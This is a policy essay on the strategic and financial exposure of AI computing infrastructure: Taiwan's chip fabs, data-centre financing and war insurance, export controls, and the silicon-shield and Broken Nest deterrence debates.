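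Markets have already fallen by about that much. In one week of November 2026, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Prices partly recovered, and the effects on other markets were limited. Losing Taiwan's chips would probably do more lasting damage, because the companies could not expect their supplies to return within a week.

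Companies have also borrowed much more to pay for data centres. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England expected about half of AI infrastructure spending to be funded from outside sources, mostly through debt. A year later, the Bank estimated that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud businesses, would issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

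The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. This figure includes leases, purchase agreements and guarantees as well as ordinary debt, and it measures obligations, not losses (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). Much of it would remain payable even if no new accelerators arrived.

Typically, a separate company borrows money to build a data centre, and its lenders rely on a hyperscaler's promise to rent it for many years. If the accelerators do not arrive, the hyperscaler may have to pay rent on an empty building, or the contract may let it withdraw and leave the lenders with the loss. Some companies also invest in the customers who buy their chips or computing, so trouble at a customer can reduce both the supplier's sales and the value of its investment.

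The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says stress is now more likely to spread from one area to another. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says current share prices depend on very ambitious forecasts of AI companies' earnings. Both central banks are worried about any event that makes investors doubt those forecasts, and a blockade of Taiwan would give investors good reason to doubt them.

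Some AI companies might gain from a chip shortage, because customers would pay more to use the accelerators those companies already owned. Nvidia would do much worse, because it would have very few new chips to sell. A strike on a few data centres, by contrast, would leave chip production untouched. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares rose about 3% after the March strikes in the Gulf. Analysts expected customers to buy extra capacity in other regions as a precaution.

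### Who pays when a data centre is hit

Commercial property policies generally exclude armed conflict, so owners who want protection have to buy separate war cover. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reported prices in April 2026 from Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. The price of a policy paying up to $100 million for damage from war or terrorism had risen from $250,000 a year before the war with Iran to $5 million.

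The amount of cover available had shrunk even more. A data-centre developer could once buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single property, but Peiser thought Aon could now arrange about $100 million at most. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* reports that cover for refineries and gas terminals in the Gulf is also limited, typically to between $200 million and $500 million, though some would cost billions to rebuild.

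Insurers will still pay for part of the damage in this war. They had about $50 billion of war policies in force in the Middle East, sold at the old, lower prices, and Peiser expected their losses to exceed the roughly $750 million that the war in Ukraine had cost them in four years. Renewed policies will probably offer less protection. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), a May note from the law firm McGuireWoods, describes tougher terms for data centres and new wording that excludes more risks.

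Governments can provide cover where insurers withdraw. The World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026) describes this happening in the Gulf, mainly for ships. A similar scheme for data centres would move the risk from the owners to taxpayers.

The owner could also try to claim compensation from the attacker. The main precedent is a 1923 ruling on the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, a British firm whose cables the US Navy cut in 1898 during the war with Spain. The company's contracts with Spain required it to carry official messages. The tribunal decided that cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war and that the United States owed nothing. Abuwasel, a lawyer who practises in the UAE, thinks claims over the 2026 strikes are very unlikely to succeed for the same reason.

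The comparison is weaker if a data centre did no military work, and nobody has shown that the two UAE buildings did any. An owner with a better legal case would still have to make Iran pay. States have occasionally paid compensation after losing a war. Iraq paid $52.4 billion through a United Nations commission for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait and made the last payment in 2022, but that took a Security Council resolution and a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

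Investment treaties offer little more. They normally protect a foreign company against the country where it has invested, so Amazon could use one against Bahrain but not against Iran. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* examines the treaty between the United States and Bahrain. Bahrain must compensate an American investor if its own forces seize the property or destroy it without military necessity. If an enemy does the damage, Bahrain only has to treat the investor as well as it treats local and other foreign companies, so Amazon could demand similar treatment if Bahrain paid hotels or banks for war damage. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE.

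Cloud customers may get their fees back, but probably not the value of their lost data. Abuwasel points to a case that three levels of Dubai courts decided in 2017, over a charter flight cancelled when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The courts made the airline operator bear the loss because it had signed the contract during the war and so should have foreseen such disruption. A court might rule differently on a cloud contract signed before March 2026, and many contracts are governed by another country's law. AWS avoided part of the dispute by suspending its charges.

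### An illustration of expected loss

Suppose a company owns a $30 billion AI campus, about the cost of Stargate Abilene, and each year there is a 2% chance of a strike that destroys 30% of it. The strike would cause $9 billion of damage, so the expected yearly loss is 2% of $9 billion, or $180 million. The inputs are invented for the example.

The yearly probability matters most because it is the least certain number. The table keeps the damage at $9 billion and changes only that probability.

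| Yearly chance of a strike | Expected yearly loss | Chance of at least one strike in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9 million | 1% |
| 0.25% | $22.5 million | 2.5% |
| 2% | $180 million | 18% |
| 5% | $450 million | 40% |
| 10% | $900 million | 65% |

If the destroyed part would have earned $3 billion a year and took a year to replace, lost revenue would raise the expected loss at a 2% chance of destruction by $60 million, to $240 million. If waiting for electrical equipment stretched the replacement to two years, the expected loss would rise by another $60 million.

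Past attacks are a poor guide to the probability of future ones. The 2026 strikes were concentrated in countries at war or close to it, so a worldwide average would greatly overstate the risk in Ohio and understate it in Kyiv. No state has bombed a large AI campus in the United States, but that fits a yearly chance of one in a thousand and one in a million equally well. The last column of the table also treats each year as independent, although a site that has just been attacked is more likely to be attacked again.

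Insurance prices in the Gulf give a rough idea of how likely insurers think a serious strike on a large data centre is. Almost any such strike would use up a $100 million policy. An insurer that charges $5 million a year for that policy will lose money if such strikes happen more often than once in 20 years. The price also has to cover the insurer's costs, profit and uncertainty, so the insurer presumably thinks the yearly chance is below 5%. By the same reasoning, the pre-war price implied a chance below 0.25%, so the upper limit implied by prices rose twentyfold in a few weeks.

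At its new maximum, the policy would pay about 1% of the $9 billion in the example. Amazon could absorb the rest, about 4% of its planned spending for 2026. A developer that had borrowed to build a single campus could go bankrupt and pass much of the loss to its lenders, even though its expected loss was the same as Amazon's.

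## How major powers treat chips and computing in defence planning

Private companies own most data centres and fabs, but several countries' armed forces now depend on them. American policy documents treat AI computing as a military resource, and Chinese military doctrine favours attacks on the systems that let an enemy's forces operate together. No major power is known to have published a plan for attacking a rival's GPU clusters or fabs, so most claims about such plans are inferences.

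### American forces on the commercial cloud

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply it with cloud computing under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). The contracts are worth up to $9 billion in total, but HSToday reports that the Pentagon committed no money when it awarded them. Military organisations order computing as they need it, and their orders have since passed $3.9 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*. The Pentagon plans to add more suppliers under a successor, JWCC Next, described in MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Says JWCC Next Will Improve Cloud Oversight*.

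Some of this computing is physically separate from civilian work. The Intercept reports that Microsoft and Amazon have cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon, and that Oracle has Pentagon-specific facilities. Google says the Pentagon uses both the company's ordinary public cloud and networks with no connection to the internet, so a Google data centre may or may not hold military work. The Department of the Navy (2026) says private infrastructure and dedicated connections under JWCC make it less dependent on any single point.

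American forces also use models from private laboratories. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to The Intercept, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up air strikes on Iran. Anthropic's deal with the Pentagon collapsed after a dispute over safety limits, so the armed forces can lose access to a model without an attack on a data centre. Anthropic built Claude partly on 500,000 chips at an Amazon site in Indiana. Destroying that site would delay future models, but the armed forces could keep using Claude if copies were running elsewhere.

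The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for the Pentagon to negotiate agreements with cloud providers and other operators that guarantee it priority access to computing in a national emergency. An enemy could therefore count commercial clusters as part of America's military strength, even if they do no military work in peacetime.

The plan also calls for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The proposed measures are technical standards and wider use of classified computing systems, which suggests that the White House was thinking mainly of spies and hackers, though the wording could also cover missile attacks.

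### Taiwanese chips and the CHIPS Act

Most weapons use older kinds of chip, some of which the Pentagon buys from American fabs it has vetted. Its purchases are only 1 or 2% of the American chip market, too small to support a leading-edge fab. For AI, the armed forces and their cloud suppliers use much the same accelerators as everyone else, so they depend on TSMC.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, warned about depending on plants so close to China for the most advanced chips. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion to subsidise fabs and $2 billion for defence microelectronics. Companies that take the subsidies cannot significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. In 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to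 make chips for the military.

The security case for the subsidies has survived a change of president. The AI Action Plan keeps the programme but tells officials to remove "extraneous policy requirements" from it. The new fabs would reduce the damage from losing Taiwan, but they cannot yet replace its supply of accelerators.

### Whether data centres count as critical infrastructure

The United States has 16 official critical infrastructure sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. Owners in each sector share information with the government through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also offers them security services. Data centres have no sector of their own, but many fall within the information technology and communications sectors. That is probably why RUSI says American rules already treat data centres as critical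 or essential.

After the March strikes in the Gulf, several people proposed going further. At a House hearing in April 2026, Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, suggested a new sector for data centres and cloud providers (CyberScoop). His written testimony (Montgomery, 2026) also made six recommendations for improving CISA's work with the owners. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls uninterrupted computing a national security priority, because a failure in the data centres that run AI systems could put vital national functions at risk. In May, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's office announced a bill requiring a security strategy for people who live near data centres, some of them within 100 feet (*Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers*, 2026).

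A separate sector would give owners a council and a main contact in government, but not air defences. An April 2026 White House order, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, calls large-scale energy infrastructure essential to national defence but does not mention data centres.

The US government is also offering military land for data centres. An order told the Defense Department, among others, to authorise them on suitable federal sites (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases for commercial data centres. The Army will consider only proposals that also include power plants. The offer is part of a programme to attract private investment,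 so protection does not seem to be the main purpose. A base has fences and guards, but it is also a more obvious target than a business park.

### China's doctrine and its own computing

China's 2015 defence white paper said the country's forces would prepare for "system-vs-system operations". The term reflects a view among Chinese military writers, described in 2018 by RAND, an American research organisation, that modern war is a contest between whole systems of forces. They think the winner is the side that can disrupt, paralyse or destroy the other's system by striking its "key points and nodes", with weapons or by other means such as cyberattacks.

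Saunders, in slides for the US National Defense University, lists the five parts of such a system as command, firepower, information operations, reconnaissance and intelligence, and support. The attacker tries to isolate these parts from one another, so that the enemy's forces achieve less together than they could separately. In later slides, Wuthnow writes that the expected result is an enemy that "loses the will and ability to resist" once its system stops working. The US Army's training command (TRADOC, 2025) says that Chinese forces prefer to attack nodes that are weak but vital, and that the approach closely parallels American tactical doctrine.

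The four accounts do not establish that China would bomb commercial data centres. All are American summaries of how Chinese forces intend to fight, and a general preference for vital nodes is weak evidence about which buildings China would choose. A cloud site running an enemy's intelligence software would fit the doctrine well, because losing it could affect a battle the same day. A training cluster or a fab would fit less well, since its loss might not affect the fighting for months.

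China's military also draws on civilian industry. Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired a Communist Party commission for it since 2017. The policy encourages the armed forces, companies and universities to share technology, staff and facilities. Researchers at Georgetown University examined several hundred Chinese military contracts for AI equipment in 2021 and found that most of the suppliers were private companies. American officials often cite the policy as a reason to restrict sales to civilian firms, although it is not evidence that any particular company works for the military.

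China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is older than the American export controls. It set up a state investment fund for the industry in 2014, and a year later published a plan to make 70% of its core components and materials at home by 2025. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The Chinese foundry SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei without EUV machines, but China still buys many of its chips abroad. In October 2025 the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

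In 2022 China began a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which steers new data centres towards eight regional hubs. Several are far inland, including the one in Inner Mongolia where Huawei has its Horinger site. Others are near Beijing, Shanghai and the southern coast, because some services need computers close to their users. The government's stated reasons were cheaper land, plentiful renewable power and regional development. Inland sites would also be harder for an enemy to reach from the sea, but the idea that this was a motive is an outside inference.

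### Policies elsewhere

Other governments mostly treat chips and computing as a matter of economic security.

| Government | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | List of core technologies, December 2023 | Protects advanced chipmaking and packaging know-how from leaking abroad |
| Japan | Economic Security Promotion Act, 2022 | Supports secure supplies of critical products, including chips and cloud software |
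| South Korea | Strategic industries law, 2022 | Supports chipmakers and restricts exports of their key technology |
| European Union | NIS2 Directive, 2022 | Makes cloud and data-centre companies manage risks and report incidents |
| European Union | Chips Act, 2023 | Aims for 20% of world chip production by 2030 |
| UAE | AI partnership with the United States, May 2025 | Promises safeguards against diversion of American chips |

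Britain has gone further than the United States by making data centres a separate critical infrastructure sector. Israel, like the United States, depends on commercial suppliers. Under Project Nimbus, according to The Intercept, Amazon and Google provide cloud computing to Israel's civilian agencies, defence ministry and state-owned weapons companies. Israel wanted the data kept inside the country. Keeping it there gives Israel legal control but makes it harder to move the work abroad in a war, as AWS advised its Gulf customers to do.

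RUSI thinks most governments do not know in detail which essential services depend on which cloud sites. Without that knowledge, a government would struggle to decide which data centres to defend first.

### Denying computing without force

Export controls can slow a rival's AI programme without a physical attack. Until 2022 the United States generally tried to keep China a generation or two behind in chips. That September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the aim should now be as large a lead as possible. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced accelerators and the equipment for making them, and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence.

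The rules also cover many chips made abroad. If a foreign fab uses American technology or machines, as TSMC does, the United States claims the right to control certain chips the fab makes for Chinese customers. Sellers of covered products have to apply for a licence, which the US government can refuse.

Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and in October 2023 the American government restricted most of those too. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the accompanying rules for chipmaking equipment covered more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024.

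Since then, the United States has both tightened and loosened its chip export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a further relaxation in January 2026. Officials would consider each sale to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 individually, rather than normally refusing a licence. Sellers had to show, among other things, that American buyers had enough supply.

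Chinese companies operating in countries such as Malaysia may have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licences, according to Quartz (2026). In May, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance saying that exporters still needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company was Chinese (BIS, 2026).

A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

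- A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

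"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about one two-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Computing at linked data centres is counted together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among them.

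It is too early to measure the effect of the November rule. The earlier controls seem to have limited how much computing Chinese companies own, which is only about a twentieth of the world's total, not counting smuggled chips. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money.

The effect of the export controls on Chinese models is harder to judge. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American leaders by using chips bought before the controls, weaker or smuggled chips, rented computing and more efficient methods. They might have done better with unlimited chips, but there is no way to test this. The controls also gave Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chipmakers, though the Chinese government was already spending heavily on them.

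China has answered with its own export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes a November 2025 deal. The United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. China suspended new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many kinds of magnets and electronics, and agreed to license exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. Governments can suspend export controls through a deal like this, but replacing a destroyed fab would take years.

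### Ball bearings, aircraft and oil

In 1943 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, a small Bavarian town whose factories made between half and two-thirds of Germany's ball bearings. Bearing production was nearly as concentrated as leading-edge chipmaking is now. Aircraft, tanks and most other machines needed bearings, so Allied planners hoped that destroying a few factories would hold up production across German industry.

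The first raid, on 17 August, badly damaged the plants. The Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American study published in 1945, found that Schweinfurt's September output was 35% of its earlier level. *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) reports that Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, put the drop in ball-bearing production at 38%. The figures are consistent if Speer meant national production, because Schweinfurt had half to two-thirds of the industry and a 65% fall there would cut the national total by 33 to 43%.

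The Americans lost 36 bombers over Schweinfurt that day and about 60, a fifth of those that had set out, in a second raid on 14 October. Because they could not sustain such losses, they did not return for four months. In that time Germany dispersed the industry, redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing and drew on its stocks. Many machine tools had survived in the ruined buildings, which made repairs quicker. The survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

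Germany also bought bearings from neutral Sweden. The Allies tried to buy up Sweden's supply first, but small bearings were still reaching Germany, according to a secret report that Winant, the American ambassador in London, cited in a February 1944 telegram. Modern export controls have the same weakness if a third country keeps selling.

Speer thought the Allies had given up too early and that continuous attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill within months. He knew the industry better than his enemies did, but his claim is about raids that never happened. Other German industries provide better evidence, because the Allies attacked them more persistently. The figures in this table come from the Strategic Bombing Survey:

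| Industry | Before the main attacks | After the attacks | Later output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweinfurt bearings | 100% | 35% in September 1943 | Back to the earlier level by autumn 1944 |
| Me 109 fighters | 725 in July 1943 | 357 in December 1943 | Total aircraft output in 1944 was more than double that of 1942 |
| Synthetic oil products | 316,000 tons a month | 17,000 tons in September 1944 | Partial recovery in November and December |

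The aircraft industry recovered because it had spare capacity and could divide production among many small workshops. Oil was already scarce, and Germany depended on 13 synthetic-fuel plants for nearly all its aviation fuel. By the summer of 1944 the Allies had also defeated the German air force, so their bombers could keep returning to plants under repair.

Cloud computing is more like the aircraft industry. Operators can often move work to other sites, so an attacker would have to keep hitting new ones. Taiwan's fabs are more like the oil plants, because they are few, their customers have limited stocks, and other fabs could replace only a small part of their output. Their machines are also far more delicate than the machine tools at Schweinfurt. But losing the fabs would take longer to weaken an air force, which stops flying within weeks without fuel but can keep using the accelerators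 it already has for years.

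## Whether Taiwan's chip plants deter an attack or invite one

Taiwan's chip plants are few, fragile and hard to replace. That makes them valuable targets, but many people in Taipei and Washington think it also protects the island, because an attack would deprive the world of the chips they make. This idea, known as the silicon shield, has two versions. One is that China would hold back because of what it would lose, and the other is that the United States would defend Taiwan to keep its supply of chips.

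### Where the idea came from

*A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) gave the idea its name. Craig Addison, a technology journalist, argued that an attack on Taiwan would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of American, Japanese and European technology companies. He wrote that Chinese officers might not realise this, but that President Jiang Zemin, an engineer and former minister of electronics, "must know" it. He also thought the United States would very probably fight to protect its supplies, as he believed it had in the 1991 Gulf War, which he saw as a war for Kuwait's oil more than for Kuwait.

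The products at stake in 2000 were mainly computers and network equipment, and the harm Addison described fell mostly on foreign companies. The theory later came to focus on China's own need for the chips. Asia Times calls this the updated version and says China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan. Andy Grove of Intel called the situation "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction" (Taipei Times, 2009). In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, argued that the company's importance to the Chinese economy deterred an attack (Taipei Times, 2022).

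### What China would lose

For this version to work, four things have to be true:

1. China needs chips from Taiwan.
2. A war would stop them.
3. China's leaders know this.
4. The loss would weigh enough to change their decision.

China needs Taiwan's chips today. Its factories put them in phones, cars and appliances, and McKinsey estimates that China would lose 16% of its national output without them, more than it estimates for the United States. But China is trying hard to reduce its dependence, and American export controls already deny it most of the best accelerators, so it would lose few of those in a war.

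In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, argues that every peacetime control on China's access to chips reduces the shock of a war. China will have less to lose if it learns to make its own chips, and if it fails, it may conclude that it can only catch up by taking Taiwan's fabs.

The table shows the logic with invented numbers. It sets China's supply from Taiwan at 100 when there are no controls.

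| Situation | Supply in peace | Supply China expects after an attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, and the fabs stop | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Controls and Chinese production cut purchases, and the fabs stop | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| The same cut, but China expects to run captured fabs | 60 | 80 | +20 |

With these numbers, Taiwan's chip plants invite an attack if China expects to capture them in working order. Export controls weaken the plants' deterrent effect, so selling China more accelerators should strengthen it slightly. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the United States has recently cleared some sales of Nvidia's H200, which is assembled in Taiwan.

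The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025) reports that Taiwan's exports to the United States have overtaken its exports to China for the first time in over two decades. This shift makes Taiwan less vulnerable to Chinese economic pressure, but it does not mean that China needs Taiwan's chips any less, since American purchases could grow without Chinese purchases falling.

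Fighting or a tight blockade would almost certainly halt Taiwan's chip production, even if nobody hit a plant.

It is less certain that Beijing sees things this way. McKinney cites two Chinese commentators, neither of whom makes decisions about war. The economist Chen Wenling, a former official at a State Council research office, called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC. The columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible "springboard" for China's economy. Both evidently understood how valuable the fabs are. But Chen Wenling's proposal makes sense only if the fabs would still work after China had taken them, so it is evidence against the shield as much as for it.

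Analysts disagree most sharply over how much losing the plants would matter to China. David Sacks argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that China's leaders would want Taiwan just as much if it were "a poor, agrarian society". He says they wanted it before chips existed, and if they use force they will already have accepted the economic cost. McKinney replies that this misunderstands deterrence. He argues that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because it would have lost more than it gained, and that for the past 25 years those losses would have included chips.

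McKinney is right that a government can hold a political goal and still be cautious for economic reasons. Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that China could wait a hundred years for Taiwan. But the long peace is poor evidence that the chip plants deter an attack. China also refrained from invading for decades before the world depended on Taiwan's fabs, mostly because it lacked the ships and feared the American navy. Chips could have made China more cautious since then without ever being the deciding reason it did not invade.

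### What the United States would fight for

American forces were protecting Taiwan long before TSMC opened in 1987. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) concludes from this history that the silicon shield is a "myth". The history shows that Washington has had other reasons to care about Taiwan, but chips could still be another.

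The Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) attributes the attention given to Taiwan "partly" to its dominance of chipmaking but "mostly" to its location, in a passage quoted by DefenseScoop. Taiwan lies in the chain of islands between China and the open Pacific. *Ten More for Taiwan*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, puts more weight on chips, citing a study that predicted an "immediate Great Depression" in the United States if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving.

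Addison's comparison with Kuwait has a weakness that has grown since 2000. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, and Kuwait's oil output was back to its pre-war level about two years later. Destroyed leading-edge fabs would take longer to replace, and an American campaign to save them could easily shut them down. The chips therefore give Washington a strong reason to prevent a war, but a weaker reason to join one that has already stopped production.

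Dependence on Taiwan can also lead Washington to move the fabs instead of defending them. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary proposed splitting chip production equally between the US and Taiwan, as a possible condition of American protection, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Taiwan has misplaced confidence in Trump's National Security Strategy*. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, refused. TSMC has nevertheless raised its planned American investment to $265 billion. The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, expects most advanced production to stay in Taiwan for the foreseeable future. It thinks Taiwan's chip industry makes an attack substantially riskier for Beijing, but that American talk of abandoning Taiwan once the fabs have moved helps pro-Beijing voices on the island.

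Taiwan's government is still making the argument. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan". The State Department responded by praising the trade relationship and welcoming TSMC's investment in the United States, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

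Some American analysts think the shield is bad for both the United States and Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that guarding TSMC's plants is no reason to fight a nuclear power, and that the investment in Arizona may come to look like "a large bribe" for protection. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) suggests that faith in the shield has probably kept Taiwan's defence spending low. Taiwan is also investing more in military drones, as Campbell (2026) describes in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*.

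### The Broken Nest proposal

*Broken Nest*, a paper by two American academics (McKinney and Harris 2021), proposes making the loss of Taiwan's chips certain if China invades. McKinney and Harris judge that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. If Beijing believes that, a threat to defeat the invasion may not deter it. McKinney and Harris therefore wanted to threaten consequences that would make even a successful invasion not worthwhile.

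"Broken Nest," by McKinney and Harris, takes its title from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole under a broken nest. It proposes that Taiwan announce it would destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. China made only 6% of its own chips in 2020, by the count the paper used, so losing TSMC's supply would halt its high-tech industries in the middle of a war and hurt them for years afterwards.

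Such a threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin Taiwan too. Once an invasion was under way, Taiwan's leaders might prefer to save what they could. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would carry out the threat once an invasion was confirmed. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could set it off. They also wanted the United States to plan the evacuation of Taiwan's chip engineers and prepare an embargo on chip exports to China.

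They did not expect any one of these penalties to be enough. They also proposed guerrilla resistance, Taiwanese missiles aimed at chip plants on the mainland, and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Washington would assure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would think it had less to lose by waiting.

Proponents of threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades cite Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but Sweden sold it ore for most of the war. If the threat worked, it was because Germany could get the ore without invading. Taiwan would be making the same threat to China, which American export controls have already cut off from many of the best chips.

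The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the American version of the shield. If the United States would fight mainly to save the fabs, destroying them on the first day would remove its main reason to keep fighting. McKinney and Harris can accept this because they wanted a deterrent that did not require American forces to fight.

### Replies in Taipei, Washington and Beijing

Officials in Taiwan rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants. The head of the National Security Bureau said in October 2022 that this was unnecessary because the plants could not run without foreign suppliers. The defence minister said in May 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States blow them up. McKinney blames the defence minister's reaction on a Chinese disinformation campaign, which spread the claim that Washington planned to bomb TSMC but left out the condition that China would have to invade first.

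American statements had made the claim easier to believe. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would destroy the plants if China took the island. Sims, in *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants*, adds that TSMC thought its factories could be neutralised much less violently. DatacenterDynamics' *Trump's undersecretary of defense for policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed* quotes Elbridge Colby, later the Pentagon's head of policy, as writing in May 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". Both men were out of office at the time, so they were not announcing government policy. They were also talking about what the United States would do, whereas McKinney and Harris had left the decision to Taiwan.

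Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, disagreed, warning that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do most of that damage anyway. Published cost estimates support him for the first year, but the fabs might restart after a settlement if they had not been destroyed.

Sacks's political objection is harder to answer. If people in Taiwan come to think that the United States, their main protector, would wreck their economy, they may be less willing to resist China. The deterrent threat could then help Beijing achieve its aims without invading. Chinese state media began discussing an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase a month later.

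The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raises the military objection that Taiwan would need advanced chips for its own missiles. The objection seems weak, since most weapons use older chips and a wafer started on the day of an invasion would probably be finished too late to help.

### What China could do with captured fabs

A captured leading-edge fab would soon struggle to operate, even if undamaged. It would need replacement parts and engineers from ASML, and Sacks lists three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines have no good substitutes. It would also need Japanese photoresist, mostly American design software, and the TSMC staff who know how to keep yields up, many of whom might flee or refuse to cooperate. Nvidia and Apple would presumably stop sending designs, though Huawei would gladly take their place.

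Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think Taiwan is protected mainly by TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers. If TSMC could make chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have good reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs and run them. An invader can pump oil from a captured field, but it could not run captured fabs without supplies from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

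Their view rests on a study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which compared international crises and how far they escalated. It found that trade in goods with complex supply chains tends to promote peace, and that bringing production home may harm it. The study is useful evidence about trade and war in general but weaker evidence about Taiwan, because few past crises involved anything like a leading-edge fab, and because it can use Taiwan only as an illustration, since there has been no war there.

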